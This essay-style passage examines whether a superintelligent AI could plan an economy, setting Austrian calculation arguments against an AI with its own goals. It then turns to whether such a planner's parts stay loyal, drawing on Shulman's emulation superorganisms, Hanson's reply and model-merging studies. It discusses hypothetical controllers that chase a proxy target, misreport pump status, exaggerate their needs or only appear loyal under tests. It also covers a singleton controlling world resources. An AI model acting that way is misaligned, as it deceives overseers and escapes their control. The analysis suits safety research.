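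### Chances that nobody has noticed

Israel Kirzner, another economist of the Austrian school, told a story about a mother who cannot soothe her teething child. A salesman offers her a colorful toy for five dollars, and the child calms down. Then she sees that the toy is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had known all the relevant facts, but it had not occurred to her to act on them.

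Kirzner's *Information-Knowledge and Action-Knowledge* (2005) distinguishes the two levels of knowledge named in its title. As Cosmos Institute applies the distinction, a planner that recorded every production method and every consumer preference would have only information-knowledge. It would still lack what Kirzner calls alertness, the ability to notice an opportunity that nobody has pointed out.

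*Entrepreneurship, discovery and search* (Teraji, 2021) contrasts Kirzner's idea of discovery with the economist Herbert Simon's idea of search. Someone who is searching knows that they lack information. The mother in the story did not know this, so she had no reason to look.

An AI could respond by searching constantly, but even a very fast one has to guess where to look, so it will overlook some opportunities. It could check whether each thing in the house would amuse a child, for instance, but a house with 1,000 small objects offers about 166 million ways to choose three of them, and most opportunities in an economy involve far more than three things. Several searchers with different habits would overlook fewer opportunities. Unlike the salesman, who wanted his five dollars, these searchers do not have to be owners, because an AI can make its parts search without paying them.

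Martinelli argues that no machine could do an entrepreneur's job. In Martinelli's scheme, an active agent, such as a speed camera, responds to a fixed trigger. A reactive agent, such as a chess program, finds its own way to a goal it has been given. Only a proactive agent sets itself new goals. Martinelli thinks only individual humans are proactive, because governments get their goals from their members, and AI systems get theirs from developers, users and training data. An economy needs entrepreneurs, who have to be proactive, so Martinelli concludes that central planning is impossible in principle, however good the computer.

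But Martinelli's examples of new goals are an entrepreneur who decides to buy gold before a wave of inflation and another who decides to sell a house in the country and rent out a flat in London. Martinelli calls these "proxy goals to make profit", so they are new means to an old end. A chess program does the same when it sets out to win a pawn in order to win the game. Machines can therefore be proactive if proxy goals are enough, but if being proactive requires new final goals, these entrepreneurs are not proactive.

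Martinelli also assumes, in a footnote, that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle, so we cannot infer from the argument what such an intelligence could do. In another footnote, Martinelli considers a dictator who personally makes every decision, and replies that no single mind could manage a whole economy. A superintelligent AI with its own goals would be much like that dictator, and the only objection left is Hayek's, which Hayek made about human minds.

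In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling quotes a related remark by Stephen Phelan from 2020, that a machine makes a poor entrepreneur because it does not care about one outcome more than another, so people have to tell it what matters. Kiesling concludes that AI cannot perform economic calculation without human input. This is true of an AI that serves people, since it has to rank outcomes by their preferences, but an AI with its own goal can rank outcomes by that goal.

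Phelan and Nikolai Wenzel reached a milder conclusion in 2023. According to Karadimas, they think AI can at best assist calculation based on prices and cannot replace prices. Karadimas objects that prices also leave some knowledge problems unsolved.

### Facts that competition creates

Hayek later described competition as a discovery procedure, meaning that it produces knowledge nobody had beforehand. When an entrepreneur offers a product at a certain price, everyone learns whether people will buy it at that price.

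Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 against the objections of the rest of the company. Surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach. The institute argues that no amount of data about what people said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

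Forecasts can also be too optimistic. Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman (2023), in *Creative evolution in economics*, describe the picturephone, an early video telephone from Bell Labs. Forecasters expected 50,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980, but the number peaked at about 100 in 1973 and had fallen to nine by 1977.

In both cases a trial revealed what forecasts had missed, but a planner can run trials too. It could put a few thousand portable players on sale and see what people give up to get them. Both trials required customers who were free to refuse, but neither case shows that a trial requires rival owners. Morita succeeded by overruling his colleagues inside one company, and Bell Labs belonged to a telephone monopoly.

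Boettke and colleagues reply that a trial can show that people like a product, but the producer also has to know whether it is worth the resources it uses. That depends on what else those resources could do in the future. In a market, someone who thinks small motors would be worth more in cameras than in tape players can bid for the motors with his own money. If he is wrong often enough, he runs out of money and has to stop.

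Under a single owner, nobody can outbid the planner, so its shadow prices reflect only the uses it has thought of and its own estimates of their worth. This is the only Austrian argument that depends on having several owners, and it is serious even for a very capable planner. An AI can imitate losses by comparing its predictions with the results and dropping projects that disappoint, but there is nobody outside it who disagrees and can act on the disagreement. It might try to compensate by having its own parts compete.

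A similar argument applies to decentralization itself. Boettke and colleagues discuss work by Piano and Rouanet, who say socialist economists simply assumed that the best number of firms was one. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that a firm's size depends on how the cost of organizing an activity inside it compares with the cost of buying from others. According to Piano and Rouanet, nobody can compare these costs without money prices, so only a market can show how many firms there should be.

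An AI could express both costs in shadow prices, but it would first have to find out how well different degrees of delegation work. It might have no better way to discover the right amount of decentralization than to try different amounts.

An AI that plans for its own ends doesn't have to find out whether consumers would want a product like the Walkman. It does need to know things like whether a new alloy will crack, but a laboratory test reveals that no matter who owns the laboratory. The AI still has to decide which of countless possible tests deserve its resources, and having no one to bid against it remains a disadvantage in making that decision.

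An AI that serves people would also need to know what consumers want. Boettke and colleagues reject Samothrakis's claim that most people's priorities are similar enough to forecast. Everybody wants shelter, but one household would give up floor space for a larger garden, while another would give up cupboards for a dishwasher. What people want from "basic communication" also changed a great deal between the landline and the smartphone. These are good reasons to let people spend limited budgets on real alternatives, but not for private ownership of the factories.

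Martinelli sets a stricter standard, requiring the plan to give each of 1,000 people the exact type of car they would have bought in a free market. A planner would fail it even if every one of them preferred the planner's car.

### Plans that change what they describe

Cosmos Institute also argues that there is no fixed economy for a planner to measure. People's preferences and expectations change as they trade, and change again when somebody observes them or intervenes. Carrying out a plan based on a model of today's economy would therefore change the economy so much that the model no longer described it.

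*The Incompleteness of Central Planning* (Nguyen, 2024) reports a more formal version of the argument, which the economist Roger Koppl and others based on work by David Wolpert. A planner who is part of the economy cannot forecast it perfectly, even if the past completely determines the future, because the forecast would have to account for its own effects. For example, if someone always does the opposite of what the planner announces, no announcement about that person can be correct.

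Nguyen goes too far, however, in saying that self-reference always leads to contradiction. Suppose that people buy more bread when they expect others to buy a lot, for fear that the shops will run out. If the planner announces a demand of *x* thousand loaves, they buy 60 + 0.4*x* thousand. If it announces 50, they buy 80 and the forecast is wrong, but if it announces 100, they buy exactly 100. A planner that does not know the formula can still get close by announcing the last sales figure it observed. Starting from 50, it would observe sales of 80, then 92, then 96.8.

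Nguyen reports that Jan Dapprich and Cockshott propose feedback of this general kind, in which the planner changes its output targets in response to what consumers buy. Nguyen objects that people could not understand why the computed plan was the best one, so they would follow it only if ordered to. But in Hayek's example, users of tin economize without knowing why it has become scarce, and nobody has to order them to.

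The problem is much smaller for an AI that plans for itself. Iron ore does not react to forecasts, and the AI's machines react to them in ways it designed. The AI may still be unable to predict all of its own later decisions, and any people in its domain who can interfere with the plan will also be hard to predict. So this argument depends on agents who respond to the planner, whether or not they are consumers or own anything.

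If an AI's plans change what people want, it can satisfy their wishes by changing those wishes. For an AI that serves people, this is a worse problem than inaccurate forecasts. Sales figures would show that people were buying what it made, but not whether they were better off.

### Uses that nobody can list

A screwdriver can drive screws, pry open a lid, stir paint or break a window. Devereaux and colleagues argue that no algorithm could list all its uses, because those depend on who has the screwdriver and in what circumstances. They call the possibilities that are not yet real but have come within reach the "adjacent possible". Whenever somebody uses one, others come within reach. For example, the telegraph made Morse code possible, though nobody could have foreseen the code when the telegraph was new.

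They also give an equation for how the number of things in an economy grows:

*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ + *P* × Σᵢ *α*ᵢ × C(*M*ₜ₋₁, *i*)

Here *M*ₜ is the number of things at time *t*, and C(*M*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of *M* things. *α*ᵢ is the chance that a combination of *i* things works, which gets smaller for larger combinations, and *P* is an overall rate of success. Ten things make 45 pairs and 120 triples, while twenty make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. With 300 things, the number of combinations of all sizes is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

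No computer could check all of these combinations, but a program could at least start to list them. According to the screwdriver argument, it could not even start on a complete list of what people might use them for.

A linear program can select only from the production methods already in its table, so somebody has to add each new invention before a plan can include it. Devereaux and colleagues argue that even pooling all existing knowledge, including tacit knowledge, would not give anyone a true picture of reality, because new possibilities keep appearing. Their claim covers every observer inside the system, so it would apply to a superintelligent planner too.

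The conclusion depends on defining a "creatively evolving" system as one in which new possibilities never stop appearing and everybody knows only a part of what there is. But an AI's economy would probably fit that definition for as long as the AI kept inventing things.

The argument therefore applies to both kinds of AI, and it depends only on the world being unpredictable. It rules out a final, perfect plan, but a market has no such plan either. Devereaux and colleagues describe how people cope by starting with incomplete plans and filling in the missing steps as they go. An AI could do the same, which would give it a good reason to let the controller at the mine try things the plan does not mention.

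They also think that differences between people produce new ideas. In their example, a teenager hears the phrase "money laundering" and takes it literally. This leads to thoughts of washing machines, then of internet-connected washing machines, then of the passwords stored in them, and finally to a new way of hiding stolen money. Identical copies of one program would be less likely to misunderstand each other usefully. If this matters, a planner would benefit from parts that think differently, though those parts could still share a goal.

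An AI that serves people has a further reason to leave them some freedom. Devereaux and colleagues cite Eric von Hippel, who found that users develop most of the important improvements to new products. People can make such improvements only if they control some goods and may use them in ways no planner approved.

### Whether a planner could simulate the market

The planner might run trials in a computer simulation instead of in the real world. Shalizi pointed out that simulated traders can reach a set of prices by bargaining, but they can do this only for goods and preferences that the programmer has already specified. To discover the Walkman in a simulation, the planner would need simulated people who react to it as real people would. Boettke and colleagues doubt that such simulations would help much with planning, because the results depend on the starting conditions and on how the programmer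 designed the simulated people, and nobody can tell in advance whether these are right.

Hayek gave a more general reason in a 1952 passage that Nguyen quotes. He held that a mind can fully explain only things less complex than itself. A complete model has to represent every detail of its object that makes a difference, so a simple machine cannot hold a complete model of a complicated one. A complete model of an economy that includes the planner is even harder, since it would have to contain the planner's model of the economy, and so on without end.

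This is a strong objection to human planners, who cannot hold a complete model of even one other person. It is a weaker objection to a planner far more complex than any human, which could perhaps simulate one person, or a thousand people, in great detail. Simulating eight billion people who influence each other would be much harder. The planner also could not fully simulate another system as complex as itself. If an AI were made up of many parts, each about as capable as the center, those parts might therefore be harder for it to predict than people are.

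Still, Hayek's limit applies to complete models, and a planner can often use a rough one, just as weather forecasters do not track every molecule. A rough model is enough to predict how much bread a city will buy. Rough models are least reliable for new products, where the result may depend on a detail nobody thought to include, such as people carrying stereos to the beach. In those cases, a planner that serves people would still have to make the product and offer it to them.

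Nguyen goes further and argues that no machine can replace the judgment of entrepreneurs, even with all the data. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Nguyen infers from this that the human mind can solve problems that no machine can.

But Gödel, in a passage that Nguyen quotes, left two possibilities open: either the human mind surpasses all machines, or there are questions about numbers that it can't decide. Nguyen's argument requires the first, which Gödel's theorems don't establish. Besides, a machine can always, in principle, choose the best of a finite list of plans by checking each one. That may take far too long, but Gödel's theorems don't concern how long a computation takes.

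Cosmos Institute complains that defenders of planning imagine a machine that they simply assume can overcome every objection, and then ask their opponents to prove it impossible. This complaint is fair when someone assumes an omniscient planner. A superintelligent planner could reason much better than people in every way and still miss opportunities, run trials that fail and be unable to predict its own behavior.

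### A formal version of Austrian economics

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, June 2026) restates the foundations of Mises's theory as axioms in formal logic. The axioms describe actors who choose among the actions available to them at each moment, use things as means, and rank their ends. The paper shows that the axioms are consistent by giving a model, checked in the proof-checking language Lean, in which Robinson Crusoe satisfies all of them.

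Komendarczyk and colleagues prove several basic propositions from the axioms, sometimes with extra assumptions. Two of these are that every choice has an opportunity cost and that each additional unit of a good serves a less urgent end.

They describe two results about calculation as part of their future research, but do not prove that calculation without prices is impossible. In the first result, two people are alike in everything the language can express, including their options and preferences. If they are swapped, every true statement in the language stays true, so without prices no formula in the language can specify which allocation is best for society.

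Lacking the knowledge that competition produces would be a difficulty for an AI that serves people, since it has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Prices are one way to do that, though a vote or a rule of equal shares would also work. An AI with its own goal needs only a ranking of its own ends, which every actor already has under the axioms.

The second planned result is that no algorithm can decide, for every economy that satisfies an enlarged set of axioms, whether some feasible allocation would achieve a given target. This is because these economies include one for every computer program and input, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. However, it is easy to tell that many particular programs will stop, and the result would likewise leave open whether an algorithm could answer the question for the one economy that a planner actually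 runs.

Komendarczyk and colleagues say they are not ruling out an omniscient planner, with full insight into every human valuation and full knowledge of the future. They leave such a planner outside their scope because Mises and Hayek were writing about "flesh-and-blood policy agents". A superintelligent AI would be neither omniscient nor human. It would run on physical hardware, so the undecidability result would apply to it as it does to any computer, but it would not have the limits of the human officials Mises and Hayek had in mind.

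## Whether the parts of one system would keep a single purpose

Several replies to the Austrian economists assume that an AI's controllers would all pursue its goal. If some don't, the AI has a principal-agent problem, which is the loss that arises when a delegate has different aims from the delegator and its conduct is hard to check.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this idea to groups of AI agents. A delegate may hide its traits before it gets the job, or its actions afterward. Economists measure how much the delegator loses by "agency rents". *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* applies this measure to AI. The factory manager who gets an easier target by misreporting collects such a rent.

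An AI might avoid these problems at first by building parts with no aims of their own. Everyone in this argument accepts that a system running a planet would have many parts, but they disagree about whether those parts would keep serving its purpose.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that brain emulations could be far more loyal workers than humans. An emulation is software that mimics a particular human brain closely enough to do the same work. Its owner can copy it like any other file, and every copy starts with the same motives. Shulman expected groups of copies to form "superorganisms", whose members would sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

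The owner saves an emulation and runs copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, while also inspecting the software directly. A copy restored from the saved file remembers no earlier tests, unlike a human employee, who may recognize a second staged test after going through one. The owner can therefore repeat a test thousands of times with small changes. Once the owner has found a loyal emulation, it can make any number of copies. The owner also replaces each copy with a fresh one after a short time to avoid value drift, a gradual change in values through experience, after which a part no longer pursues what the planner wants.

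Deletion also raises output, because the owner can save an emulation at its most rested and alert, copy it whenever a short job comes up, and delete the copy when the job is done. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks shorter than an hour.

Most people would refuse to work on these terms, but Shulman replied that some already hold views that would allow it. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. A soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies carried on her life. An AI that was never human might not need persuading. A seminar abstract from the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends the argument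 to intelligent software in general and compares the result to social insects.

Loyal copies could do without some institutions that people need. A company that breeds better emulations would normally rely on patents and courts to stop its customers from copying them. But the members of a superorganism would refrain from excess copying because they all want the group to profit. Copies of one saved state could also staff an entire bureaucracy or police force, perhaps with one monitor for every other resident.

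Shulman proposed that states that distrust each other form joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. They would let each member raise the alarm independently and allow only short public messages. Regular resets would keep the inspectors from taking secrets back to their own side. A planner unsure of its own copies could adapt this method by building two lines of monitors separately and having them watch each other.

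Copies with identical values can still have conflicting interests. If two copies each want "my own survival" and only one computer is left, only one of them can get what it wants. Shulman's partial remedy is for the founder to change its descendants' values. Even a fairly selfish emulation has a reason to do this, because if it creates two successors and cares equally about both, it will want them to care equally about each other. A planner designing parts from scratch could avoid the problem by giving them goals about the state of the world rather than about themselves.

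In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an advanced AI could preserve complex values for a very long time, because digital files allow error correction and because copies in many places would survive a local disaster.

Storing extra copies of data can make errors very rare. Suppose a system stores three copies of every digit, and each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong before the next check. If the system restores each digit by majority vote, it can make a mistake only when at least two copies fail, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. Adding more copies reduces the chance further.

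This works even if nobody can isolate the goal from the rest of the AI. The system can store the whole original mind, run it again later, and ask it whether the current parts still do what it wanted. Finnveden and his coauthors conclude that such institutions could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt them.

That seems right about the record, but a perfect record of the goal doesn't make the parts pursue it. Somebody still has to check each part against the record. The original mind can also judge only what it understands. After a century of new technology, it might not understand a mine controller's explanation of what the mine is doing.

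### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who had written about an economy of emulations since the 1990s, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (October 2011). He accepted that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubted that shared values were an easy way to get them.

Hanson's broadest argument is that larger systems tend to share values less closely. The parts of one brain have more closely matched values than the members of a family or a species, and a team or a firm is more united than a nation. Successful systems often enforce loyalty in small groups but achieve much less of it in large ones. If sharing values were as easy as Shulman supposed, large systems that did it should have won more often. Hanson added that even if emulations made loyalty easier to secure, this would imply only that loyal groups would be somewhat larger than today's, not that one would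 cover the world.

The comparison is suggestive, but in nature larger groups are usually also less closely related. The tens of trillions of cells in a human body share nearly the same genome and cooperate far better than a few dozen unrelated animals. A million fresh copies of a program are as alike as two, so Hanson's observation applies more strongly to copies that have worked in different places for years.

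Hanson also objected that values may not be separable from the rest of a large mind. When parts of the mind adapt to different local circumstances, their values may change along with everything else, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. He suspected Shulman of thinking that a mind's values fit in a small file, which is no harder to install in a million places than in one.

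He also thought Shulman's remedies would reduce innovation. If an owner permits only brief copies of one central emulation, whatever those copies learn disappears with them. If the owner lets them adapt to different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge them back into one mind with all their skills. The copy with the best average performance across jobs may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution and culture have already spent a long time fitting human minds to loyal teams, so selecting for even more loyalty might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

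Finally, Hanson argued that property, contracts and trade could secure most of the same gains. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its computing. It would have to accept such deals peacefully, but it wouldn't need to be devoted to a superorganism. Society would need property rights anyway to stop one family of copies from robbing or enslaving another, and applying them within a family would take little extra effort.

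That last step doesn't carry over to a planner without rivals, which has no other families to guard against and would have to create a property system just for its own parts. It would also need enforcers, and contracts do little if the enforcers are disloyal. But the planner would need reliable loyalty only from this small group, which it could check much more thoroughly than a million mine controllers. Using Shulman's methods for the enforcers and Hanson's for everyone else looks more practical than using either alone.

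In a postscript, Hanson conceded that workers copied from the same highly trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to share values. But he saw no reason why this would lead to much more coordination on larger scales, and noted that even agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly.

### Reliable copies and adaptable parts

A planner loses some effectiveness by tightly controlling its parts, as military units show. Units that can make decisions in the field generally fight better than units that have to wait for orders, but the same freedom lets them depart from the commander's aims. Some people conclude that even a singleton cannot escape the principal-agent problem.

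Ant colonies seem to avoid the conflicts of purpose found in human organizations. One explanation is that most of these conflicts arise because evolution shaped each person to reproduce as an individual. The parts of a designed system would not have this history. Bees provide a test of this explanation because workers in the same hive are not all genetically identical. There is some evidence that they favor close relatives when choosing which larvae to raise as queens, so loyalty to the hive seems to weaken when workers are less closely related.

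Cancer is a harder case for the optimists, since tumor cells harm the body even though they descend from the same fertilized egg as its other cells. But cancer depends on copying errors, and engineers can copy files far more accurately than cells copy DNA. Perfect copying would have been a disadvantage in evolution, because a species whose genes never changed could not adapt when its environment changed.

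As the comparison with DNA shows, accurate copying can't prevent every change in a controller, because one that has to deal with unexpected events must also change after it has been copied. To prevent these later changes, a planner could store three copies of all the controller's instructions in read-only memory and wipe everything else at regular intervals. The controller would keep no long-term records and would destroy itself if the three copies ever differed. This would stop it from drifting, but would also stop it from learning, for example, that its furnace runs hot in summer.

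A planner might accept this if it expected disloyalty to cost more than bad furnaces. What it loses depends on how the disagreement starts.

### A target that only approximates the goal

The simplest way to make a part disloyal is to give it the wrong instructions. Suppose the tin mine has ten crews. Each week, a crew can either dig four tons of tin, worth 1 per ton to the planner, or tend the pumps. A flood costs the planner 200, and each additional crew on the pumps halves the chance of a flood.

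| Crews on the pumps | Tons of tin | Chance of a flood | Expected flood loss | Average value to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20% | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 36 | 10% | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 32 | 5% | 10 | 22 |
| 3 | 28 | 2.5% | 5 | 23 |
| 4 | 24 | 1.25% | 2.5 | 21.5 |

The planner would like three of the ten crews on the pumps, but it rewards the controller for tons of tin because they are easy to weigh. The controller puts all ten crews on digging and sets a production record, but its work is worth nothing on average.

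The planner could set the controller a penalty of 200 for every flood. In this example, that would bring the two back into agreement, because flooding is the only harm the target left out. But a real mine can also poison a river or use up spare parts that a hospital needs, and the planner has to think of each harm before it can set a penalty. The planner could instead give the controller the planner's complete goal, but the controller would then have to work out how its decisions affect the hospital, which delegation was supposed to make unnecessary.

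The planner can instead set a fixed rule that three crews stay on the pumps at all times, which takes less work and protects the mine against a bad target. But in a drought, the chance of a flood might be a tenth of the usual figure. The best choice would then be to put every crew on digging, for an average value of 36. The rule would hold the mine to 27.5, nearly a quarter less.

So far the controller only has a bad assignment, which the planner can replace. The danger is greater if training on the target makes shipping tin one of the controller's final goals. The controller would then have a reason to report that the pumps were in good order even if they weren't, because the planner would take crews away from digging if it knew the truth.

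### Learning from different experience

Two controllers that start with the right goal can also diverge as they learn from different experiences. For example, one might work at a mine where reports of shortages are usually exaggerated, while its copy works near a hospital where they are usually true. After a year, the first gives such reports little weight. It may have learned a sensible belief about the local people, or it may have become indifferent to shortages. If beliefs and values are stored separately, the planner can check that the values are unchanged. If Hanson is right that they are mixed together, the planner has to infer from the controller's behavior whether its beliefs or its values have changed.

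Shulman's remedy is to reset the controller to its saved state, which also erases what it has learned. Suppose a controller needs five days to learn its mine and produces nothing useful until then. Resetting it every ten days wastes half its time, while resetting it every fifty days wastes a tenth but gives it longer to drift. To reduce this waste, Shulman proposed saving a new state after the learning and making the short-lived copies from that. This recovers most of the lost time, but the saved mind now has local experience, so the planner has to test its loyalty again. With a million different mines and factories, the planner would have a million saved states to test, and would have to repeat the tests whenever local conditions changed enough to require new learning.

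### Selection for parts that win resources

A planner will want to give more computers to the controllers that use them best. But some controllers may do well because they are slightly better at obtaining resources.

Suppose one controller in a thousand exaggerates its needs, and the number of exaggerators therefore grows 2 percent faster than the number of other controllers in each round of allocation. After about 350 rounds, exaggerators make up half the population. If the planner reallocates computers every day, this takes less than a year, even though no controller has changed its values and no copy contains an error.

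Shulman's own plan for improving emulations involves selection of this kind. He suggested training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. This favors whatever raises test scores, so if the test includes loyalty, it will favor both loyal copies and copies that are good at appearing loyal.

The planner can prevent this by copying only from an approved original, never from whichever part has grown fastest. But then useful discoveries no longer spread by themselves. When a controller finds a better way to run a furnace, somebody at the center has to notice it, work out why it succeeded and add it to the original. A compromise would let methods spread freely while the goals stay fixed, but somebody would again have to be able to tell methods from goals.

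### Errors in self-modification

An exact copy of a program is easy to make and can be checked against the original digit by digit, but an improved version can't be checked this way because it is a different program. A redesigned controller may also describe the world in new terms. If its old goal was to keep up the supply of "tin" and its new model of the world contains only alloys and their properties, someone has to translate the goal and may get it slightly wrong.

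Small risks add up over many revisions. If each revision has a 99.9 percent chance of preserving the goal, the goal has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand revisions. Checking every revision against the stored original would help, although a simple original may not evaluate a cleverer successor well. The planner could also forbid parts from modifying themselves and instead issue all improvements from the center after long testing, but the parts would then face new problems with old designs until testing ended.

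A planner without rivals can delay a change while it checks the effects, because nobody will overtake it. Shulman worried that unrestrained competition among emulations would force them to adopt any change that made them more productive, even if it also made insanity or a change of values more likely. Those that stopped to check would go out of business. He thought emulations might want to create a singleton partly to escape this pressure.

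### Combining what separate copies have learned

Hanson guessed that specialized emulations would be hard to merge, and engineers have since tried something similar with language models. AI companies now often train several copies of one general model on different subjects and combine the results. These specialists are much simpler than Hanson's adapted workers, and they start from the same original, as Shulman's copies would.

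The cheapest method works directly on a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Engineers subtract the original's weights θ₀ from those of each specialist θᵢ to find what training changed, and add the changes together:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + c₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + c₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

Each c sets how much of a specialist's change to keep. Distillation, which takes more compute, trains a single student model to reproduce the specialists' outputs.

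*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on two sets of three specialists. The specialists in one set had learned mathematics, following instructions and querying databases, and those in the other had learned three kinds of multi-step task. With models of 8 billion weights, adding the changes together recovered 99 percent of the specialists' gains over the original model, and distillation recovered 97 to 99 percent. With models of 1.7 billion weights, adding recovered only 87 percent. Adding also did worse when the specialists' skills overlapped.

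One model with 8 billion weights, trained on all three subjects at once, did about as well as the three specialists. This counts against Hanson's suggestion that a generalist would be much worse at each job, though three subjects are a small sample of the jobs in an economy.

Developers have merged larger groups of specialists. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling five specialists into one model, because simpler methods produced a "see-saw effect" in which improving the model in one subject made it worse in another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports distilling more than ten specialists. Distillation can also damage skills that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes how Nvidia addressed this for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model by using an earlier version of the student model as an extra teacher for those skills.

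Other experiments support Hanson. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged the weights of 25 random groups of eight specialists. In two thirds of the groups, at least one specialist's skill fell by more than 30 percent, and only one group kept every skill within 10 percent of its original level. The merging method mattered much less than the choice of tasks.

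Cao and colleagues explain this by how differently the specialists represent the same input internally. If Δ is the greatest distance between two of these representations, and they lie in a space of d dimensions, the limit on merging is a squared error of

Δ² × d / (2(d + 1)).

This is best read as a worst case, in which all the specialists are equally far apart. Two specialists differ along a single line, so d is 1 and a compromise halfway between them has a squared error of Δ²/4. Eight equally distant specialists span seven dimensions, so the squared error rises to 7Δ²/16. The error keeps growing as the number of different specialists increases, but it levels off at Δ²/2.

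Specialist models also tend to merge less well the longer they train separately. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), training language specialists for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their accuracy from 78.2 to 81.9 percent, but made the models merged from them at least 2.4 percentage points worse. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a measure of interference between specialists grows roughly as the square root of the amount of text they train on separately, so four times as much text would roughly double the interference.

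*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) provides the closest match to Hanson's parts that "evolve independently". The study used twelve publicly available variants of each of four original models, with training goals that overlapped or even conflicted. Only the oldest and simplest of six methods for merging the variants reliably improved on the original model, and the gain was generally below 1 percent.

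Merging therefore works well only when the copies have diverged little. In Xie and colleagues' 8-billion-weight models, combining the specialists changed the measured weights by less than 0.7 percent. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that larger models merge more successfully, and that each additional specialist adds less benefit than the last. So a planner could merge its controllers often, before they had diverged far. It would give up some specialist skill, since the best specialists in these experiments were those that had trained alone the longest.

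Hanson was thus too pessimistic about whether short-lived copies could pass on what they learn. But these experiments tested skills, not goals. A student that imitates a mine controller's decisions may also learn to neglect the pumps, and frequent merging could then spread one part's drift to all the others.

### The planner's own alignment problem

Alignment is the task of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. A superintelligent planner would face the same task as human developers, because it would be making its own parts. Its intelligence would help it test them, but the parts best suited to making difficult decisions would also be the hardest to predict.

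A planner that can't be sure its parts will keep its purpose has a reason to delegate less. Suppose its economy is worth 100 if it makes every decision centrally and 105 if it delegates, but the delegates might drift from its purpose and take everything. Delegation is then worthwhile only if the chance of that is below about 4.8 percent, because 105 × 0.952 is roughly 100.

The result changes if a disloyal part can do only limited harm. If the worst outcome is the loss of one mine worth 1, the planner ends up with 104 instead of 100 even if that loss is certain. An unsure planner therefore doesn't have to decide everything itself. It can let the mine's controller run the pumps and choose the shifts while withholding the powers that would let disloyalty spread, such as the power to copy itself, build computers or redesign its own software.

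The planner could also favor simple controllers that it can fully inspect over more capable ones that it can't. But a simple controller can handle only the situations its designer foresaw, so the planner would have to handle the rest. A planner that trusts its parts less would therefore have to take on more of the work discussed under the calculation debate.

Keeping decisions at the center does not entirely remove the problem, because the center also has to learn and improve. Each new version of the planner is in effect a delegate of the previous one, with far more power than any mine controller. A planner that can't verify that its successors will keep its purpose has reason to delay its own upgrades, but it would then have to run a changing economy with outdated abilities.

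## How much the centre must be told, and how long messages take

A planner with perfectly loyal parts still has to find out what is happening at every site, decide what to do, and send instructions back before conditions change. Hayek argued that no centre could do this, but he did not say how much information it would need or how fast. Computer scientists have since worked out fairly exactly how much information is needed, and physics limits how fast it can travel.

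### Counting the messages

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits several parties must exchange to answer a question when each has only part of the relevant information. It puts no limit on the parties' own computation and usually assumes that they all follow the agreed procedure honestly. No human ministry met these assumptions, but an AI with loyal parts and enormous computing power might, so a limit that holds under them also applies to the AI.

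Suppose two warehouses carry the same million products, and each has a list of the ones it has run out of. They can find out which list is longer if one warehouse sends the other the length of its list, which takes about 20 bits. Finding out whether any product is out of stock at both can take a number of bits proportional to the number of products. Alexander Razborov proved that this holds even if the warehouses can exchange any number of messages and accept a small chance of error.

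*Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) applied this approach to Hayek's argument. It models central planning as a procedure in which everybody reports once to a planner, who must then decide everything, and a market as one in which people exchange messages over several rounds. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had similarly noted that a command economy needs only two exchanges of information, but that its messages are much longer than those of a market, where prices may keep adjusting for a long time.

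In the simplest case, there are n people and n goods. Each person wants one good and has a private list of those they would accept, and the planner tries to give as many people as possible something on their list. With a million goods, naming one takes about 20 bits, while sending a list takes a million bits, one for each good. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that if each person sends a single short message, the planner may serve only about 1/√n as many people as it could with the full lists.

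The proof uses a case like this. Of the million goods, 2,000 are popular. Each person would accept 1,000 of the popular goods and one unpopular good, chosen at random from the rest. Nobody knows which goods are popular, so people can't tell which of the goods they would accept is the unpopular one. If everyone names one of the goods they would accept at random, only about 1,000 people name their unpopular one, and at most 2,000 others can get a popular good. The planner therefore serves about 3,000 people, although the best allocation would serve more than 630,000.

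A second round solves this particular case. The planner announces which goods are gone, and these include all the popular ones because hundreds of people asked for each. Everyone crosses them off, which leaves most people with only their unusual good to ask for.

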